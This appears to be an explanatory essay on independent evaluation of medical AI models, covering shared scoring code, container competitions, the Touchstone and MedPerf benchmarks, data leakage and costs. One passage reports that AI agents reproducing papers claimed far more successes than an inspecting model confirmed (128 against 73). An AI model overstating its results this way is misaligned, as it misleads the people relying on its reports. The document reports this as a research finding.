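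The final list has 42 main items. Organisers state, among other things, who could see the test answers and when, who paid for the challenge, and how its patients differ from those the method is meant for. Maier-Hein and colleagues also say that people who label the test cases have labelled extra training data for only some teams, and they warn against allowing this.

Challenge organisers do provide details when a form requires them. Organisers of older challenges typically reported only 62% of the facts on a similar list. For its 2018 and 2019 conferences, MICCAI required anyone proposing a challenge to fill in at least 90% of 40 essential items, and the median proposal covered all 40. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lists differ and the second figure comes from proposals rather than published papers.

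A complete checklist can still contain wrong answers, just as some retinal papers described their scoring in a way that didn't match the scores. Software that grades papers from their text alone has the same weakness. *ARA* (2026) lists several such tools, including one that uses a language model to assess studies in radiomics, which turns scans into large sets of measurements.

### A common scoring program for seizure detection

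Using the same scoring program prevents groups from counting the same result in different ways. In seizure detection, for example, the shared CHB-MIT protocol can credit a model many times for one long seizure, while other groups count each seizure once. *SzCORE* (2024) offers free scoring code, a reporting checklist, a standard form for results and a website that displays them.

The program counts events instead of windows. An alarm counts as a detection if it overlaps any part of a seizure, or if it comes up to 30 seconds before the seizure starts or 60 seconds after it ends. Alarms less than 90 seconds apart count as one, so repeated alarms don't improve a model's score. The program splits events longer than five minutes, and it calculates scores for each patient before averaging them, so a patient with many seizures doesn't dominate the result.

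These rules are fairly generous, since even a very short overlap is enough. But they are the same for everyone, so two scores from the same recordings are comparable. They don't prevent leakage, because authors still train the model and choose the recordings.

### Submitting a program instead of predictions

If authors hand over a finished program and organisers run it on private data, the authors no longer control the test. Teams usually submit a container, which packages the program with all the software it needs. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran a competition of this kind with the SzCORE scoring rules. Nineteen teams sent 30 programs, of which 28 ran successfully. The test data were 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy hospital. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures in these recordings.

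On average across patients, the winning program found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 32%. Nearly all the programs had scored higher in their developers' own tests.

The developers had tested their programs on other recordings. The Danish ones included children and patients who could move around with portable equipment, which probably made seizures harder to detect, so the gap doesn't prove that the developers made mistakes. We can't tell from the competition results how much of the gap came from these differences and how much from leakage or tuning, but in either case the developers' scores were a poor guide to how the programs would perform at this hospital.

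The winner's first place was also uncertain. A program called HySEIZa had an F1 score of only 24% but a better average rank across patients than the winner, and the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. For 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five highest-scoring programs correctly detected a single seizure.

A container also fixes the cut-off for raising an alarm. One team entered two versions of its program that both had an F1 score of 27%. One version detected 49% of the seizures with seven false alarms a day, and the other detected 30% with two. A hospital might strongly prefer one of these, or a setting in between that nobody submitted. Dan and colleagues suggest that future methods let doctors adjust this trade-off.

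Containers let companies compete without revealing their code, and the containers can be run again later. The organisers have kept their platform open to new programs, and other hospitals can add private recordings.

### Touchstone: inventors train the models and outsiders test them

The seizure teams could train on any data, so a good result might reflect better data as well as a better method. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in training data by giving everyone the same 5,195 CT scans from 76 hospitals. The inventors of 19 algorithms for outlining nine abdominal structures trained their own algorithms. A team led from Johns Hopkins University then tested the algorithms on 5,903 other scans.

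This arrangement addresses a common complaint that, in comparisons such as *nnU-Net Revisited*, rival methods might have done better if their inventors had run them. The table shows average Dice scores in percent for seven of the Touchstone entries.

| Method | Type | Johns Hopkins (5,160 scans) | Basel (743 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | Convolutional | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| MedFormer | Convolutional and transformer | 89.0 | 80.0 |
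| STU-Net-L | Convolutional | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| U-Net, configured by nnU-Net | Convolutional | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | Convolutional | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Swin UNETR | Transformer | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR | Transformer | 83.3 | 46.8 |

An ordinary U-Net configured by nnU-Net came within 0.3 points of the best entry at Johns Hopkins, while the two transformers did much worse. These tests, which nnU-Net's developers did not run, support the earlier finding. Bassi and colleagues are cautious about the reason, because most of the leading methods combined a convolutional design with nnU-Net's automatic setup.

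The larger test set gave a clearer ranking. At Johns Hopkins, at most four methods tied for first place on any organ, compared with up to eight on the smaller Basel set. Testing at a second hospital also revealed failures that testing at only one would have missed. SAM-Adapter, another of the 19, scored 90.4 for the right kidney at Johns Hopkins and 8.5 in Basel. However, the training collection contained other scans from the Basel hospital, so the Basel set was not from an entirely new source.

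Better labels mattered more than most of the differences between leading methods. The teams' feedback helped the organisers find errors in 32.4% of the training outlines of the aorta, the body's main artery. After the organisers reduced the error rate to 5.4%, a retrained ResEnc L scored 88.0 for the aorta at Johns Hopkins, up from 81.4. Its average rose to 89.5, above MedNeXt's 89.2, although MedNeXt might also have improved with the corrected outlines.

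### Testing inside hospitals without moving the data

Touchstone's private scans came from one hospital. Collecting scans from dozens of hospitals is difficult because of privacy law, the risk of theft and the cost of preparing the data. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that sends the models to the hospitals instead. The benchmark's organizers supply programs for preparing the scans and calculating scores. Each hospital prepares its own data, runs the submitted models on its own computers and returns only the scores.

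MedPerf's largest trial was a 2022 challenge on outlining brain tumours, which Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. It tested 41 models on data from 32 institutions, 24 of which had not contributed to the earlier challenge it built on. The added hospitals more than quadrupled the number of test cases. The models did well on average, but their performance dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed on individual patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that such models may need adapting to each hospital before widespread use.

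A central test set drawn from a few hospitals could easily have missed these failures. But when a model does badly at one site, organisers who can't see the scans may struggle to tell whether the cause is the model, the scanner or the hospital's labels.

The early users of MedPerf also complained that the documentation was thin, that error messages gave little help, and that administrators had to check by hand whether each model suited each dataset. Karargyris and colleagues have since rewritten the documentation. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, a comparison from September 2026, notes that MedPerf still has no complete system for translating between hospitals' data formats, so each benchmark needs its own conversion program.

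### What journals, conferences and regulators require

Luis Martí-Bonmatí has suggested that no AI paper should be published without independent validation, which would be a big change for journals. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 82% of imaging journals have a data-sharing policy, but almost none require sharing. Only 12% of radiology articles share their primary data.

Martí-Bonmatí also proposed that journals affiliated with the European Society of Radiology publish a paper only if its authors deposit their data in EUCAIM, the EU's cancer-imaging infrastructure, which verifies anonymisation and controls who may use the data. When he spoke in 2026, radiology journals had not widely adopted compulsory deposit.

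Tobias Penzkofer of the Charité hospital in Berlin explained at the same congress why depositing scans is risky. Removing the patient's name from a file's header isn't enough, because the name may also appear in the image, and software can reconstruct a face from a head scan. This is an argument for testing models inside hospitals, where outsiders never receive the scans.

Conferences have done more to encourage checking than to require it. MICCAI's compulsory form covers challenges, not ordinary papers about new methods. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says the machine-learning conference has made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track. Researchers first publish their reproduction in the journal TMLR, and a committee then selects papers to present. The track gives people who check other groups' work a publication and a chance to present it, but it doesn't require results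 from new methods to be checked.

Regulators oversee products rather than papers. Karargyris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that agencies in the United States, Europe and India agreed on the need for large-scale validation and had started drafting rules. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals, but a company can calculate them from a test it designed and ran itself, so this requirement alone does not make the evaluation independent.

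### How rarely two parties measure the same model

A second party rarely measures a model's score again unless this is required. The best figures on this cover AI in general rather than medical AI. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in those records.

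The only party to report a score was often not the model's developer. Developers were the sole source in 15.1% of cases on benchmarks for AI agents, the highest share of any benchmark type, and in 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure therefore means that hardly anyone repeats a measurement, not that developers produce nearly all the scores. Medical papers on new methods may be quite different, since their authors normally test the method themselves.

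Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Many of these gaps could be due to different settings or to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Readers usually can't tell the cause, because 96.5% of all results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both developers and outsiders had reported a result, the outsiders had recorded 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers none.

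### AI agents that re-run papers

AI agents could make it much cheaper to measure published results a second time. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Each agent received the paper, any materials released with it, and enough computing time for the experiment. It had to install the software, run the experiment and get a result close enough to the published number.

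| What the authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes in 400 attempts, but a separate language model that inspected the logs and outputs found only 73. It found 10 successes for one agent that had claimed 43, and 27 for another that had claimed 19. The inspecting model was also imperfect, though it agreed fairly well with human graders.

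The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average 29% of the available computing time, so a lack of it was seldom the problem.

These success rates probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They also report that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test that uses only papers whose released code is known to work.

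In a much larger effort in the summer of 2026, volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) explains that participants published a logbook of each attempt, including simplifications and failures, and that an automated judge checked it. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, which summarises a post by the event's organiser, Abid, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

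An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range, and nobody knows how many of these failures were due to the agent, chance or the original authors. In the ICML event, different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Evaluators should therefore not accuse a paper of error until somebody has found the cause of the discrepancy.

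Even a successful reproduction doesn't show that a result is sound. An agent that followed the default settings in Dani and Liebe's seizure code could have confirmed BIOT's large gain without noticing the fault behind it. Agents may learn to look for such faults.

None of the RECLAIM papers needed restricted data, because the benchmark treated anything that required a permission request as unavailable. Many medical papers would be excluded under that rule, and agents can't re-run them unless a hospital gives the agents access to its data.

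### Who pays for the tests

Computing is probably the smaller part of the cost. The seizure competition used 334 hours on graphics processors, which would cost less than $700 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a faster chip. It also used about 98,000 hours on ordinary processors, but the organisers finished everything in two weeks. RECLAIM attempts cost $12 on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction when failed attempts are included.

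Expert labels are much more expensive. Radiologists outlined nine structures in each of the 5,160 Johns Hopkins scans, over 46,000 outlines in total. Bassi and colleagues write that outlining a single structure took from minutes to hours. At only ten minutes each, the outlines would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The cost per method tested falls as more groups use the same test set, which favours permanent benchmarks over a new test for every paper.

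Independent evaluations still need funding at the start. Two charitable foundations funded Touchstone. Swiss public money funded the seizure competition, and the company Ceribell paid for the prizes but gave up any control over how the competition was organised. Hospitals have less reason to contribute. Karargyris and colleagues point out that a hospital may carry most of the risk of sharing its data while the AI developer gets most of the benefit. Preparing and storing data is also costly. AuntMinnieEurope reports that at one US institution, data managers, anonymisation, computing infrastructure and storage take up about 6% of research grants.

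Testing models inside hospitals reduces the risk, but it does not reduce the work of preparing and labelling scans. If independent tests become a condition of publication without enough funding to cover them, groups at poorer institutions will find it hardest to comply.

### Evaluators who have methods of their own

The people best able to run a comparison often have a method of their own in it, as Isensee and colleagues did in *nnU-Net Revisited*. Touchstone reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. The inventors of the methods it compares never had the Johns Hopkins scans, so they could not tune their methods to them. But many of the inventors, including members of nnU-Net's group, co-wrote the Touchstone paper, so they had a say in how it describes the results.

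Excluding everyone with a competing method would leave few people who know how to run the tests. A more practical safeguard is to fix the scoring rules before anyone submits and to publish every entry's results. Under the BIAS checklist, organisers should also state whether members of their own institutes may compete and win prizes.

Outside evaluators with no method of their own can still set up someone else's method badly. They can guard against this by first reproducing an undisputed result, as Johny and Sankoorikal did with BIOT. Most of the successful RECLAIM agents started from the authors' program, and those that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

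### Test data that leak or age

Hidden test sets do not always stay hidden. The organisers of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon published the test scans and kept only the expert outlines private, while BTCV's organisers released both. Other researchers, short of labelled scans, later outlined the Decathlon's test images themselves, and scans from both test sets ended up in newer public training collections. Bassi and colleagues warn that a model trained on those collections may have learned from the same cases that the two leaderboards use to rank it.

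Test scans can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating, because a developer who downloads a large collection may not know what it contains. Bassi and colleagues therefore keep both the Johns Hopkins scans and their outlines private, and say they would need a new private test set if they ever released any.

*MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical language models, regularly changes its questions. Developers either connect their model to the platform, which sends it a random selection of questions, or download a selection and upload the answers. The correct answers stay on the server, and the platform limits how often anyone can submit. The questions still reach the developers' computers, so by the standard of Sculley and colleagues, each one has leaked after its first use.

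Changing the questions makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new questions may be easier. Organisers who have kept the submitted containers can solve this by running the old models on the new test. They can't do the same for a model they reached only through a company's server, since the company may have changed it or switched it off.

Data also become outdated, even if nobody leaks them. The Danish seizure recordings date from 2018 to 2020, and a program that does well on them may do worse on recordings from newer equipment. The platform's organisers hope that other hospitals will add recordings, and Touchstone's organisers have promised to repeat their challenge for at least five years with larger datasets.

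### Private test data that nobody else can inspect

Keeping test data secret stops teams from tuning their methods to it, but also hides errors in the data. The teams in Touchstone helped find the faulty aorta outlines because they could inspect the training scans. If the same errors had been in the private test set, the teams would have seen only low scores for the aorta, and methods that copied the errors would have ranked higher.

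As a precaution, the Touchstone organisers had radiologists draw all the Johns Hopkins outlines by hand and a more experienced colleague confirm each scan. They also tested every method on the public Basel scans, where anyone can inspect the images and repeat the scoring. Dan and colleagues likewise ran the open-source seizure programs on three public datasets. A public test can't rule out errors in the private one, but if a method does well on one and badly on the other, organisers have a reason to check both.

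More detailed results would help too. Bassi and colleagues plan to give teams their score on every test case, along with facts such as the patient's age and sex. A team could then notice, without seeing a scan, that its method fails on one group of patients or that the scores for a few cases look implausible. But detailed scores also make it easier to tune a method to the test, so organisers would have to limit how often each team can submit.

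An outside radiologist could also check a random sample of the private outlines under a confidentiality agreement. This would cost far less than labelling a new test set, and it would give readers an estimate of the error rate without releasing any scans.
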